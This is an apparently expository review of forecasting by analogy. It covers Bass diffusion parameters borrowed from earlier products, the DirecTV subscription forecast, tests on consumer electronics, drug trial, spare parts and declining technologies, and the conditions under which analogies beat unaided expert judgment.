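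A computer can also choose the analogues by finding a new product's *nearest neighbours*, the earlier products most like it on a set of measured traits. As with ShapeFinder, using more neighbours evens out their peculiarities but brings in worse matches. In 2006, Ilonen and colleagues used a similar method to estimate mobile phone use in one country from its use in similar countries. But the data from the similar countries covered the same years as the estimates, so a real forecaster could not have had them. Ilonen and colleagues acknowledged this and described their results as the best accuracy anyone could hope for.

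Regression uses all the available analogues and estimates how p and q vary with a product's traits. For p, the equation has the form

p = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where each x is a trait, such as price, and each b is the effect of that trait in the earlier products. The forecaster enters the new product's traits and reads off its p, then does the same for q. For example, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products that took longer to get from development to market had a lower p and a later sales peak. This trait is useful because a company knows it before launch.

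Regression can describe old products well without predicting new ones. Albers reports a 1999 study by Bähr-Seppelfricke of 20 durable goods and telecommunication services, in which the products' traits together explained 85% of the variation in the data. Products that people could give as gifts, for instance, had a lower p and a higher q. But when she tested the equation on data she had not used to fit it, the predictions were not very satisfactory. With only 20 products and six traits affecting both p and q, some of the apparent effects were probably coincidences.

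Ordinary regression also treats every analogue's p and q as equally reliable, even though estimates from 40 years of sales data are much more reliable than estimates from five. *Hierarchical Bayes* methods correct for this by giving more weight to the more reliable estimates.

All these methods are biased towards success, because a product that fails quickly leaves too short a sales record to fit a curve to. The available analogues are therefore mostly products that sold well. Seymour Fox, by contrast, included the 40% of teams that had given up when he recalled other curriculum teams for Kahneman. The Bass model can't represent that kind of failure, because its adoption always reaches m in the end. Lilien and colleagues recommend allowing for the chance of failure separately, but add that little is known about how the sales of failed products develop.

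### The DirecTV forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind was for DirecTV, an American satellite television service. Customers bought a small dish and paid a monthly fee. Satellite Today (2000) dates the sale of the first system to 17 June 1994.

In *DIRECTV*, Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) describe the subscription forecast they made in 1992, two years before the launch. They based the parameters partly on a survey of potential customers' intentions and partly on "guessing by analogy". According to Goodwin and colleagues, the forecasters asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable television subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Kivirinta and colleagues report that the forecast put the eventual market at 16% of American households with television.

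Bass and colleagues compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it "quite good". By the end of November 1999, DirecTV and its rival EchoStar together had more than 11 million homes, according to Next TV's *DBS Eyes Record Sales in 2000*.

The managers were probably right to reject colour television. In Albers's data, colour television sales peaked in the fourth year, but satellite television was still adding customers at a rising rate in 1999, its sixth calendar year. In the first 11 months of that year, DirecTV gained 42% more new customers than in the same period of 1998, and EchoStar 70% more.

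Those growth rates also suggest that the estimate of m was too low. In the Bass model, sales always peak before half of the eventual adopters have adopted, so if growth was still speeding up at 11 million homes, the final number should have been above 22 million, or about a fifth of households. The 16% forecast implies about 17 million at 2003 household numbers, assuming it covered satellite television as a whole, as the published abstract suggests, and not DirecTV alone. Price cuts or competition could also have produced a burst of growth that the basic model leaves out.

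A forecast can be good for five years even if m is wrong, because a low m with a high p or q can produce nearly the same early curve as a higher m with a lower p or q. Goodwin and colleagues point out that the comparison had only five observations. All five were for one product, and they were not independent, since most of one year's subscribers were still subscribers the next, so the case is closer to one successful forecast than to five.

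It is also unclear how much the analogue contributed. The survey supplied some of the parameters, and other people came fairly close without this method. Media analysts expected satellite television to gain 8 to 10 million customers by 2000, according to Time's *Cable Gets Dished*. They had the advantage of forecasting about two years later, when the first dishes were already selling. To find out whether choosing cable mattered, a researcher would have to score a forecast that used colour television as the analogue and kept the same m.

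### Missing years in the sales record

Even a well-chosen analogue gives misleading parameters if part of its sales record is missing. Records often begin some years after launch, and a forecaster who treats the first recorded year as the launch year will conclude that the product took off much faster than it did.

The model gives the size of this error. Suppose a product has a p of 0.03 and a q of 0.38, but the first three years of sales are missing. By the end of those three years, 15% of eventual adopters already have the product, and their influence has raised the adoption rate among the rest from 3% to 8.7% a year. A curve fitted from this point matches the remaining sales exactly, but with a p of 0.087 and a q of 0.32. Anyone who uses these values for a new product will expect sales to peak after 3.2 years instead of 6.2.

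Colour television may be an example of this bias. If the fourth-year peak in Albers's data is the 1968 peak, the data begin in 1965, 11 years after the first sets went on sale. Goodwin and colleagues mention a method by Jiang and others for reducing the bias, along with corrected values of p and q for 39 products.

Forecasters sometimes leave out the early years on purpose because the Bass curve doesn't fit them well. New kinds of durable goods often sell very slowly at first, for ten years on average according to studies that Goodwin and colleagues cite. Bass advised against using the model until adoption had reached 1–3% of its peak level. But a forecaster who follows this advice also has to predict when the new product will take off, and can't do that using p and q from a later stage of an analogue's life.

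A sales record can also be too short. Before sales peak, the data contain little information about where total adoption will level off, and the fitted m tends to be close to the number of adopters so far. If m is too low, the curve has to be steeper to fit the same sales, so q comes out too high and p too low. In a 1997 study by Van den Bulte and Lilien, cited by Albers, extending the record to include 10% more adopters raised m by 5% and p by 15% on average, and lowered q by 10%.

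In the earlier example, a record that is too short by this amount would give a p of 0.026 instead of 0.03 and a q of 0.42 instead of 0.38. The two errors almost cancel in the timing of the peak, which stays at 6.2 years, but forecast peak sales would be 8% too high.

DirecTV's record shows how much can remain uncertain. Kivirinta and colleagues fitted the model twice to its subscriber numbers from 1994 to 2002, first with m fixed at 17.3 million, the number implied by the 16% forecast, and then with m estimated from the data.

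| | m fixed | m estimated |
|---|---|---|
| m | 17.3 million | 12.8 million |
| p (per year) | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| q (per year) | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Subscribers after 5 years | 5.0 million | 5.2 million |
| Subscribers after 8 years | 10.0 million | 10.4 million |
| Subscribers after 15 years | 16.5 million | 12.8 million |

*Calculated from the published daily values of p and q, with time counted from the end of 1994.*

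The two curves are within 4% of each other at both five and eight years, but q is 70% higher in one than in the other. A forecaster taking DirecTV as an analogue in 2003 could have used either value of q.

Older products, whose sales peaked long ago, offer complete sales records, but they may spread more slowly than new ones. Goodwin and colleagues found evidence that q has been rising over time for consumer electronics. They suggest estimating the rate of increase and adjusting older analogues for it, although they knew of no research that had tried this. Without an adjustment, estimates of q are likely to be too low from old products with complete records and too high from recent products with short ones.

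## How accurate are sales forecasts made from earlier products?

Forecasts that borrow p and q from earlier products are usually far off when made before launch. In a test on 21 consumer electronics products, the better methods gave yearly forecasts that were off by about half of a product's average annual sales, even though the researchers supplied the market size. Forecasts improve a great deal once the new product has some sales of its own.

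### The consumer electronics test

In earlier tests, Thomas checked his method against two data points, and the DirecTV forecasters had five. Goodwin and colleagues used 210, from a trade association's records of American sales of 97 electronic goods. The analogues were the 23 products launched before 1995, and the forecasts used only their sales up to 1995, the data a forecaster would have had at the time. The targets were 21 products launched later, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones.

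For each target, the researchers fitted a Bass curve to its actual sales and kept only m. They then took p and q from other products in several ways. They used two sets of published averages, one for 13 electronics products and one for nine. They also drew analogues at random, making 1,000 selections for each number of analogues from one to 22. To choose analogues by similarity, they scored each one against the target on 13 traits and used the closest one, three or five. They also averaged p and q across all 23 analogues, and used regression to predict p and q from the traits.

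| Source of p and q | MMAPE | Without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own sales | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Best analogue, chosen in hindsight | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| All 23 analogues | 53.3 | 50.5 |
| Five most similar | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| Regression | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| Three most similar | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Single most similar | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| Published averages, nine products | 69.0 | 70.2 |
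| One random analogue | 69.3 | 66.1 |
| Published averages, 13 products | 103.1 | 89.7 |

*Average error as a percentage of a product's mean annual sales. Products with more years of data count for more.*

A forecast of zero sales every year would score exactly 100 on this measure, because each year's error would equal that year's sales. The published averages for 13 products therefore did slightly worse than this zero-sales forecast.

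The first two rows are benchmarks that a forecaster could have reached only by luck. Even a Bass curve fitted to the target's own sales is off by 13.7%, because real sales don't follow a smooth curve. The best of the 23 analogues has an error of 30.1%, but nobody could have known before launch which one it was. Most of the increase in error from 30% to more than 50% comes from not knowing which analogue is best.

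Personal video recorders inflate the average errors. They supplied only nine of the 210 observations, but the error for them was 269% with the three most similar analogues and 402% with the worse set of published averages. Without them, the four methods that combine several of the study's own analogues have average errors between 46.8% and 51.0%. One statistical test suggested that averaging all 23 analogues was slightly worse than the other three methods (P = 0.04), but Goodwin and colleagues warn that they had made several comparisons.

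No method was the most accurate for more than four of the 21 targets. The worst method overall, which used the published averages for 13 products, was the most accurate for four.

### Similar products and random ones

Choosing a similar product helped surprisingly little. Forecasts from the single most similar product had an error of 64.9%, compared with 69.3% for forecasts from a product picked at random. Goodwin and colleagues found no significant difference between them (P = 0.33).

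The published errors are consistent with a small advantage for forecasting from the most similar earlier product. For 15 of the 21 target products, this gave a smaller error than the average for a randomly chosen product. But a random choice would also beat that average more than half the time, because a few very poor analogues raise it. The most similar product could also give a very large error. For DVD players the error was 113%, compared with 50.5% for a random analogue and 15.7% for the five most similar products together.

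Some of the traits were relevant. Among the 23 analogues, products that cost more days' wages had a lower p, and products that supplied entertainment had a higher q. The regression equations explained 63% of the variation in the logarithm of p and 84% for q. But the equations forecast later products no better than a plain average of all the analogues did. Another weakness of the similarity score was that it gave irrelevant traits as much weight as relevant ones.

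Broad product categories were no better as a guide to choosing analogies. Goodwin and colleagues also examined published values of p and q for 54 products launched between 1815 and 1991, in groups such as agricultural equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference in either value between the groups. With only 54 products they could have missed a modest difference, but a forecaster can't assume that two products will spread alike just because both are electronic.

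Combining analogues helped more than choosing them carefully. With random selections, the average error fell from 69.3% for one analogue to 53.3% for all 23, and most of the improvement came from the first five or six. The difference between lucky and unlucky selections also shrank as more analogues were combined.

Green and Armstrong had found the opposite for conflicts, where forecasts from the experts' closest analogue alone were more accurate than those from any pool. Matching products on the 13 traits was a much worse way to find the informative case than the experts' judgment, so adding less similar products reduced accuracy only a little.

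### Old products spread more slowly

Many of the targets spread faster than any average of the analogues would suggest. Goodwin and colleagues tested whether this reflected a real change or just short sales records, which tend to inflate estimates of q. They estimated q from both the launch period and the number of years of data, and found that both mattered.

They report that q rose by 0.485 between the two periods, but this is the gap for a product with no years of data, because their equation lets the effect of record length differ between the periods. At ten years, the average length of the targets' records, the equation gives a q of about 0.36 for the older products and 0.65 for the newer ones. This gap of nearly 0.3 fits better with the regression forecasts, which underestimated q by 0.26 on average.

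This error is still large, slightly larger than the difference between the q values of 0.38 and 0.64 in the earlier example. A manufacturer that based its forecast on the older products would have built too little capacity and built it too late.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth. They also cite Decker and Gnibba-Yukawa, who point to the rapidly falling prices of modern technology. Incomplete data may also explain part of the gap. The study was meant to exclude products whose data began long after launch, but its analogues include home radios, with data from 1950, and blank audio cassettes, with data from 1985. Both had already been on sale for about two decades or more, so their fitted q is probably too low.

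Whatever the cause, a forecaster in 1995 could not have measured a change that had not happened yet. The published averages had the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because their sales records began on average in 1964 and 1974, compared with 1979 for the study's own analogues. Goodwin and colleagues say they can only speculate about why those averages did so badly.

The problem should be worst for products unlike anything before them. In a 2014 review of pre-launch forecasting, Goodwin and colleagues suggest that for radical innovations, the chance of finding an analogue with a similar pattern may be so low that forecasters should not use the method.

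### How far the 50% figure can be trusted

A company forecasting before launch would have to estimate m, but Goodwin and colleagues took it from the targets' own sales. They acknowledge that this probably makes their errors too small.

For products that were still growing, though, the borrowed m may have made the analogues look worse. The smartphone record, for example, covered only seven years from 2003. The fitted curve, probably with the low m and high q typical of short records, matched smartphone sales to within 2.1%. But when the researchers kept that m and replaced the q with one from an older product, the forecast had too few buyers, and they bought too slowly. Even the best of the 23 analogues was off by 45.1%. An analogue with a lower q might have done better with a larger, more realistic m.

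The use of m did not apply quite equally to all the methods, although Goodwin and colleagues say it did. The similarity scores and the regression also used m as a trait, along with the number of years of sales, and a forecaster would know neither at launch. The researchers also judged other traits, such as how soon people would replace a product, after many of the targets had been on sale for years. The methods that used traits therefore had some help from hindsight, but they still did not clearly beat a plain average.

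The sales data also include repeat purchases, which the Bass model leaves out. This may explain part of the 13.7% error that remained even when the curve was fitted directly.

The 21 targets also provide fewer than 21 independent tests, because a method that suits one product will often suit similar ones. Seven of the targets are kinds of television, including high-definition sets, plasma sets and a general category of digital sets, and two more are digital and personal video recorders.

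The study's most important limitation for judging the method is that it has no competing forecasts, either from unaided managers or from a simple baseline such as equal sales every year. Instead, Goodwin and colleagues compare their results with surveys of companies. A 1967 study of 16 firms found an average error of 49% for new consumer products. In a 2002 survey, managers reported an average accuracy of 40% for products that were new to the world, which Goodwin and colleagues take to mean an error of about 60%. These figures use different measures and cover different products. The companies also had to forecast the size of the market, so if their errors really were around 50–60%, they did about as well as the study's forecasts on a harder task.

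The 2014 review found no research on how well managers directly forecast a new product's yearly sales before launch. Goodwin and colleagues expected them to do badly, since people have trouble extrapolating even simple trends and usually underestimate exponential growth. That expectation is reasonable, but without such research, sales forecasting has no equivalent of the main comparison in conflict forecasting, between analogies and unaided judgment.

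### Against a company's own forecasts

A study of Dell computers comes closer to such a comparison. Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting Product Life Cycle Curves*, fitted simple shapes to the sales of past products, grouped products with similar curves, and used a group's typical curve to forecast a new product. Triangles and trapezoids worked best. A triangle describes sales that rise steadily to a peak and then fall, and a trapezoid adds a flat stretch in the middle.

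Hu and colleagues list launch dates for a total of 170 products in an appendix. *Forecasting new product life cycle curves* (2019), the published version of their paper, reports an average absolute error about 2–3% lower than that of Dell's own forecasts. The working paper reported a 3–4% reduction. If the published figure is a relative reduction, a forecast that had missed by 1,000 units would miss by 970 to 980 instead.

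The gain is small, but Dell's own forecasts were a much harder benchmark than those of an expert with a two-page description, because Dell launched computers often and could learn from each one. Its new models also resembled their predecessors far more than a smartphone resembled a corded telephone, and their short lives left complete sales records. Under these conditions, past products gave slightly better forecasts than an experienced company's, and the method was simple enough for planners to check. In *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product*, Waikar quotes a description of the curve as a starting point that planners can adjust, for instance when they know a promotion is coming.

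### Once the first sales are known

After launch, the new product's own sales show the scale of demand, so forecasters need similar earlier products only to estimate how sales will change over time. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, tested a very simple way of doing this to predict how many people would try a new product, meaning buy it at least once, in its first year.

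The forecast uses earlier launches to estimate what share of the people who try a product within 52 weeks will have tried it by a given week. Across 12 national launches of foods and prescription drugs, that share averaged 0.31 at week 13. If 6% of households have tried a new biscuit after 13 weeks, the forecast for the year is 6% / 0.31, or about 19%.

The choice of analogues still matters. Wright and Stern also had data on 19 launches in small American test cities, where a new product is in all the shops from the start. The average ratio at week 13 was 0.60 in those cities, so the same 6% would imply 10% by the end of the year. Someone who used the test cities to forecast a national launch would predict about half as many buyers.

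To measure accuracy, they forecast each launch from the ratios of the others.

| Weeks since launch | National launches | Test cities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 33% |
| 8 | 57% | 24% |
| 12 | 26% | 22% |
| 16 | 18% | 22% |
| 20 | 11% | 18% |
| 24 | 10% | 14% |
| 36 | 7% | 6% |

*Average absolute error in the forecast of first-year trial.*

After four weeks, a national launch has usually reached only 5% of its first-year total, so the method multiplies the early figure by 20, which also magnifies any chance effects of distribution or advertising. By week 24, the multiplier is less than two. Some of the improvement in accuracy is also automatic, because the people who have already tried the product count toward the total being forecast.

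Wright and Stern later ran a better test, using data on 34 more drugs that doctors had begun to prescribe. They kept the old ratios from the analogues and compared the resulting forecasts with those from a straight line and from the best of the standard statistical models, which they fitted anew to each drug. Forecasts of first-year trial made at week 13 were off by 26% with the analogues, 28% with the model and 41% with the straight line. At week 26, the errors were 13%, 15% and 25%.

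Their abstract gives a much larger advantage, a 43% reduction in average error over the remaining weeks of the year compared with the model. The analogue forecast starts from the actual number of people at week 13, whereas a fitted curve may already be slightly off at that point. This probably explains much of the difference in the weeks just after. For the year-end total, which most managers would ask for, the reduction was 8%.

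For the 12 original launches, the gain seems bigger at week 13, when the error was 13% for the analogues and 28% for the model. But the 13% appears to leave out the five American launches, which had no figures for that week. With those launches included, the analogues' error was 26% a week earlier and 18% three weeks later.

Wright and Stern also mention a check on 47 British brand extensions. They forecast that an average of 5.35% of households would have bought the product by the fourth quarter, and the actual average was 5.7%. Because this is a single forecast of an average, it is weak evidence of how far off the method would be for any one brand.

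### Pooling incomplete records

Calculating the ratios requires earlier launches with a full year of data. A maker of spare parts may have no complete records, because demand for a part can last for decades. Goldsmith and Sachs (2025), in *Spare part demand forecasting in every phase*, therefore fitted one Bass curve to the incomplete records of many parts. They first divided each part's monthly demand by its total demand to date so that parts with high and low demand could share a curve, then scaled the forecast back up.

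They tested this on 175 parts from a car manufacturer, with nine years of demand for each. They hid the later years and forecast the total demand for those years.

| Years of data used | Bass curve for each part | Improved single-part method | Pooled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 58% | 32% |
| 5 | 53% | 52% | 25% |
| 6 | 39% | 38% | 22% |

*Average absolute error in the total demand for the remaining years.*

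Pooling data across parts removed nearly half the forecast error. Four years of pooled data gave a better forecast than six years of a part's own data. This is the strongest result for analogous products in any of these tests. A plausible explanation is that monthly demand for a single part is low and irregular, so its own record is little help in predicting where the peak will be, but the irregularities cancel out over many parts.

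The error also kept falling well past five or six analogues. With four years of data, it was 49% with a pool of five parts, 35% with 50, and 32% with 100. Goldsmith and Sachs tried first grouping the parts by the shape of their demand, but this did not consistently improve the forecasts, because the groups were smaller and the parts were already similar. Electronics products differ more from one another, so averaging over a larger pool can't produce the right forecast for any one of them.

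Two features of the test made the method look better than it is. Goldsmith and Sachs chose only parts whose growth, maturity and decline were all visible within the nine years. A manager can't do this, because no one knows in advance which parts will keep growing. The parts in the pool were also sold over the same years as the target, not earlier, so a change over time, such as the rise in q, could not distort the forecasts.

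Their simulations show when pooling makes forecasts worse. They generated artificial demand from five different curves and pooled all five after five years. The error fell from 98% to 22% for the curve that would peak latest, at seven and a half years, because the other curves included the decline that its own record lacked. But the error rose from 30% to 81% for the curve that had peaked earliest, after two and a half years, because its own record already covered most of its life cycle and the other curves obscured it.

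### Technologies in decline

MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, tested analogues on whole technologies that were declining. His 25 series included American steam locomotives, Japanese vinyl records, Australian dial-up internet and black-and-white televisions in several countries. He forecast each series from the point where it had fallen to half its peak.

The technologies declined at very different speeds, so MacRae rescaled time. He divided the period in which each one fell from 95% to 50% of its peak into ten equal steps, so a step is one year for a technology that took ten years to fall that far. He then forecast each technology's next four steps by averaging the other 24 curves.

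| Steps ahead | Straight line | Analogues | Logistic curve | Bass curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 16.9% | 13.2% | 19.5% |

*Average absolute percentage error over all steps up to the one shown.*

The analogues were about as accurate as the best fitted curves, but a straight line through the last three points was more accurate than any of them. Part of its lead is artificial because, where a series had only a few yearly figures, MacRae filled the gaps with straight lines between them, so the last points before the forecast and the first one after it could lie on the same line. On the original yearly figures, the straight line was the most accurate method one year ahead but less accurate than the logistic and Bass curves by the third year. MacRae did not test the analogues on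 those figures.

The errors are much smaller than the 50% for electronics, mainly because the task is easier. The forecaster already knows the first half of the decline, including its speed, and predicts a short stretch of the rest. A technology's share also can't fall below zero, whereas a new product's sales can grow to almost any size.

MacRae also asked British managers with forecasting experience to forecast 12 of the 25 declines. He told them that declines tend to follow an S-shaped curve. He showed 149 managers the past figures in a table and 135 the same figures in a graph, then averaged each group's forecasts. One year ahead, the table group's average was off by 11.7%, compared with 15.9% for the logistic curve. Four years ahead, the managers were off by 45.2%, compared with 25.5% for the curve.

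The managers look better on MacRae's preferred measure, which compares each method's errors with those of a forecast of no change. Over four years, the table group's error was 30% of the no-change forecast's error, and the logistic curve's was 34%. The two measures give different results because even a small miss is a huge percentage error when a technology has almost disappeared. On either measure, the managers did better than the research on exponential growth would suggest, although a single manager would probably have done worse than the average forecast of more than a hundred managers.

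This still doesn't show whether analogues beat managers. MacRae tested the analogues on all 25 series with rescaled time and the managers on 12 series in ordinary years, so their errors can't be compared directly. The managers also saw the first half of each decline, so their task was very different from forecasting sales of a product nobody has bought yet.

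## Which conditions made analogies beat unaided judgment?

No experiment has varied the conditions one at a time, so the evidence for each comes from comparisons within and between studies, and from psychology experiments on single steps of the method. Support for a condition is strong if different kinds of test agree, weak if the evidence is limited or indirect, and conflicting if reasonable tests give opposite results.

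### Several analogues

A forecaster who stops at the first case that fits an existing belief can't tell whether that case was typical.

Government officials often reason from analogies. Green and Armstrong cite Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which concluded that forecasts from analogies lay behind most decisions early in the Vietnam War. Its subtitle names Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu. Officials could consider only the analogy that supported the policy they wanted. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938 without preventing war, supported fighting, while Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, supported staying out.

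In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May collected cases in which American officials had picked a poor analogy or hardly examined it. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the routine they proposed. Officials first list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they list its likenesses to the present case and its differences from it. May thought they should keep talking until they had at least three of each. Officials also put odds on what they expect and ask what new evidence would change their minds.

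Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, took the comparison seriously, and dropped weaker ones with Suez and the Berlin blockade. The case is poor evidence that the routine improves forecasts. The Pearl Harbor comparison was a moral argument against attacking rather than a forecast of what the Soviet Union would do. Neustadt and May also chose the case knowing that it had ended well, and nobody has counted the decisions that went badly after equally careful discussion.

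Experiments give better evidence. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investment decisions and found that using a whole class of similar cases worked better than using a few that the decision maker knew well. *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* reports that forecasters often look for one similar situation in their experience and then adjust it slightly. This worked reasonably well when outcomes were highly predictable but quite poorly when they weren't, in both a theoretical analysis and an experiment.

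A short calculation shows why predictability matters. Suppose each outcome has a part that depends on the case's traits, with variance T, and a part that is luck, with variance L. Even an analogue with exactly the target's traits had its own luck. The expected squared error of three forecasts is then:

- 2L for copying one perfect match, because the analogue's luck adds to the target's;
- L(1 + 1/n) for averaging n perfect matches;
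- T + L for ignoring similarity and using the average of all past cases.

Copying one match therefore beats the overall average only if traits explain more than half of the variation in outcomes (T > L). With five matches, the threshold falls to a sixth.

A single analogue can still be useful if the forecaster moves the estimate from it towards the overall average. The best weight for the analogue is the share of variation in outcomes that traits explain. Suppose traits explain 40% of the variation in film revenue, the average film earns $100 million and a perfectly matched film earned $150 million. The forecast should then be $120 million, which is the average plus 40% of the $50 million difference. People who adjust a remembered case only slightly will usually stay too close to $150 million. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a similar correction towards the average for experts' own predictions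 in 1979.

*Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018), an entry in a forecasting competition, is an exception that fits the calculation. It replaced its usual forecast with the continuation of the single most similar stretch of past data, but only if the match was nearly exact. The best correlation thresholds were 0.99 for daily data and 0.995 for hourly data, and about a third of the daily series and 40% of the hourly ones met them. A match that close is unlikely to be luck, although some of the matched series may have measured nearly the same thing.

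The evidence strongly supports using several analogues to forecast quantities, and the tests on electronics and conflict deaths agree. It only weakly supports using several to choose an outcome from a list. Green and Armstrong's experts with several analogues did much better than those with one, but the experts chose how many to list, and Litsiou found no such difference among her students. Most of the advantage also seems to come with the second analogue. Experts with two or more had 39% less error than chance, and those with three or more had 42% less.

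Schoenegger and colleagues included three relevant prompts in their tests on language models, which averaged a Brier score of about 0.22. Asking for analogical reasoning improved the score by 0.002, asking for several comparison classes by 0.004, and asking first for the historical frequency of similar events by 0.011. None of these gains was statistically significant.

Finding cases need not take long. In *Bias busters*, Koller and Lovallo (2018) describe how Kalev Sepp, a former special-forces officer, compiled a list of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts for the US military in Iraq in 2004. He did it alone in little more than 36 hours. They report that the list informed decisions about strategy, but they don't say how accurate any forecast based on it was.

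### First-hand knowledge of the analogues

In the conflict study, forecasts based on analogues the forecaster knew first-hand were right more often than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. First-hand knowledge might help because someone who took part in a dispute knows why it ended as it did, while news reports may give only the ending.

Research on memory suggests why knowledge of a particular field might matter more than long experience. In *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices* (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021), people completed sentences such as "A balloon floating is like ___ because ___". A novice might name something else that floats on air. A better answer is oil rising above water, since both the balloon and the oil rise because they are less dense than what surrounds them. That principle is central to geoscience, and expert geoscientists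 often gave such answers without prompting. When the principle came from outside geoscience, they needed prompting as much as everyone else did.

This fits Green and Armstrong's finding that years in conflict management did not improve accuracy. But Goldwater and colleagues measured which analogies people produced and did not ask them to forecast anything.

In the private-equity study, the few analogies that did worse were the familiar ones, which is a reason for caution. The two findings are compatible, because knowing a case well helps an expert interpret it but is a bad reason for choosing it. This condition has weak support, and it applies only to interpreting a case.

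### Outcomes that carry over to the target

An analogue is useful only if its outcome can inform a forecast about the target. A list of options makes this easier because the expert only has to decide which option is closest to the analogue's outcome. An expert who remembers a percentage still has to work out what it implies for a case of a different size.

The tests with lists produced larger gains on the whole than those that asked for numbers, but the two groups of tests also differed in their subjects, experts and procedures. Savio's change from numbers to ranges comes closest to a direct test, but he changed the policies and the participants at the same time. A cleaner experiment would give the same question to two similar groups, one with ranges and one without.

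A list can also hide a bad match, such as the one between a government merger and a share offer in Telco Takeover.

The more successful methods for forecasting quantities, such as ShapeFinder and those of Wright and Stern and of Goldsmith and Sachs, used no list but put past outcomes on a common scale. The important condition seems to be a scale on which large and small cases can be compared, and a list is one way to get it. The evidence for this is weak, because rescaling was only one part of each method and its separate effect is unclear.

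### A fixed rule in place of the expert's verdict

A rule stops experts from listing analogues and then ignoring them. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, describe how company planners might come to ignore past cases. Planners forecasting the effect of a promotion receive information from several departments, and much of it has no known predictive value or none at all. Earlier research suggests that such details can distract people from the average effect of past promotions.

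People who receive forecasts can make a similar mistake. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 55,000 forecasts from a tournament on world events, along with the written reasons for them. A language model scored each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, including the use of analogies, and a formula combined the scores. In the part of the data that people had also rated, the combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. Raters strongly preferred longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a second data set, the human ratings did about as well as the combined score at predicting the accuracy of individual forecasts, but worse at identifying the better forecasters.

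This is a reason to distrust impressively detailed analogies. It supports using fixed criteria, but not any particular rule for turning analogues into a forecast.

Direct tests give conflicting results on whether replacing the expert with a rule improves accuracy, and any gain is probably small. Green and Armstrong's rule did slightly better than their experts, but in Savio's tests the rule and the participants were about equally accurate. Combining human judgment with a rule may work better than either alone. In *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems*, forecasts improved significantly when people had both a database of past cases and a simple linear model, which predicts an outcome by adding up weighted traits.

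### Similarity on the traits that drive the outcome

Gray and Holyoak argue that a good analogy matches causes and effects, however different the two things look. In their example, waves on water help predict what sound will do because both weaken with distance and rebound off large barriers. The wetness of water makes no difference to these predictions.

People often fail to recall such cases even when they know them. Gray and Holyoak describe a classic experiment in which students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Another 30% did so after reading about a general who split up his army and sent small groups down different roads to a fortress.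 A further 30% succeeded once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. So half of the students who could use the story needed the hint to do so.

Surface resemblance strongly affects whether a case comes to mind. Goldwater and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino, who gave people problems based on the plots of popular films they had seen many times. People used the plot in 70% of trials when the problem resembled the film in both surface and structure, but in only 15% when the structure alone matched.

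Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), in *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, found a different pattern when they recorded seven hours of an economics reading group of academics and graduate students. The speakers made 97 analogies. The two coders agreed on how to classify 88 of them, and 78% of those had no obvious surface resemblance to the subject. But the speakers mostly used analogies to give an example or create a mental picture. Someone illustrating a point already knows what the analogy has to show and can search for a case that fits, whereas a forecaster doesn't know how the target will turn out. I therefore expect the film study to be closer to forecasting.

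Prompting can improve recall. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that people remembered more structurally similar cases after comparing two examples of the same kind of negotiation. In the geoscience study, non-experts also produced more analogies with the same cause when asked for them. An administrator could therefore ask experts what is causing the situation they are forecasting before asking what it reminds them of.

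It's less clear that choosing analogies by similarity improves accuracy. In the electronics test, the most similar product was hardly a better guide than a random one, but ShapeFinder's close matches clearly beat random ones. Wright and Stern had an obvious reason to separate test-city launches from national ones, whereas nobody knew in advance which of the 13 traits mattered for electronics.

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, compared traits on a much larger scale, using records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm, they ranked earlier firms by one trait and selected a fixed share ranked just above and just below that firm. They used the selected firms' later sales growth as the forecast, expressed as a range of outcomes with probabilities. The best trait was the change in a firm's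 operating margin, its operating profit as a percentage of sales, over several past years. Industry, the usual basis for comparing firms, was the worst trait for forecasts one, three and five years ahead, but not for ten.

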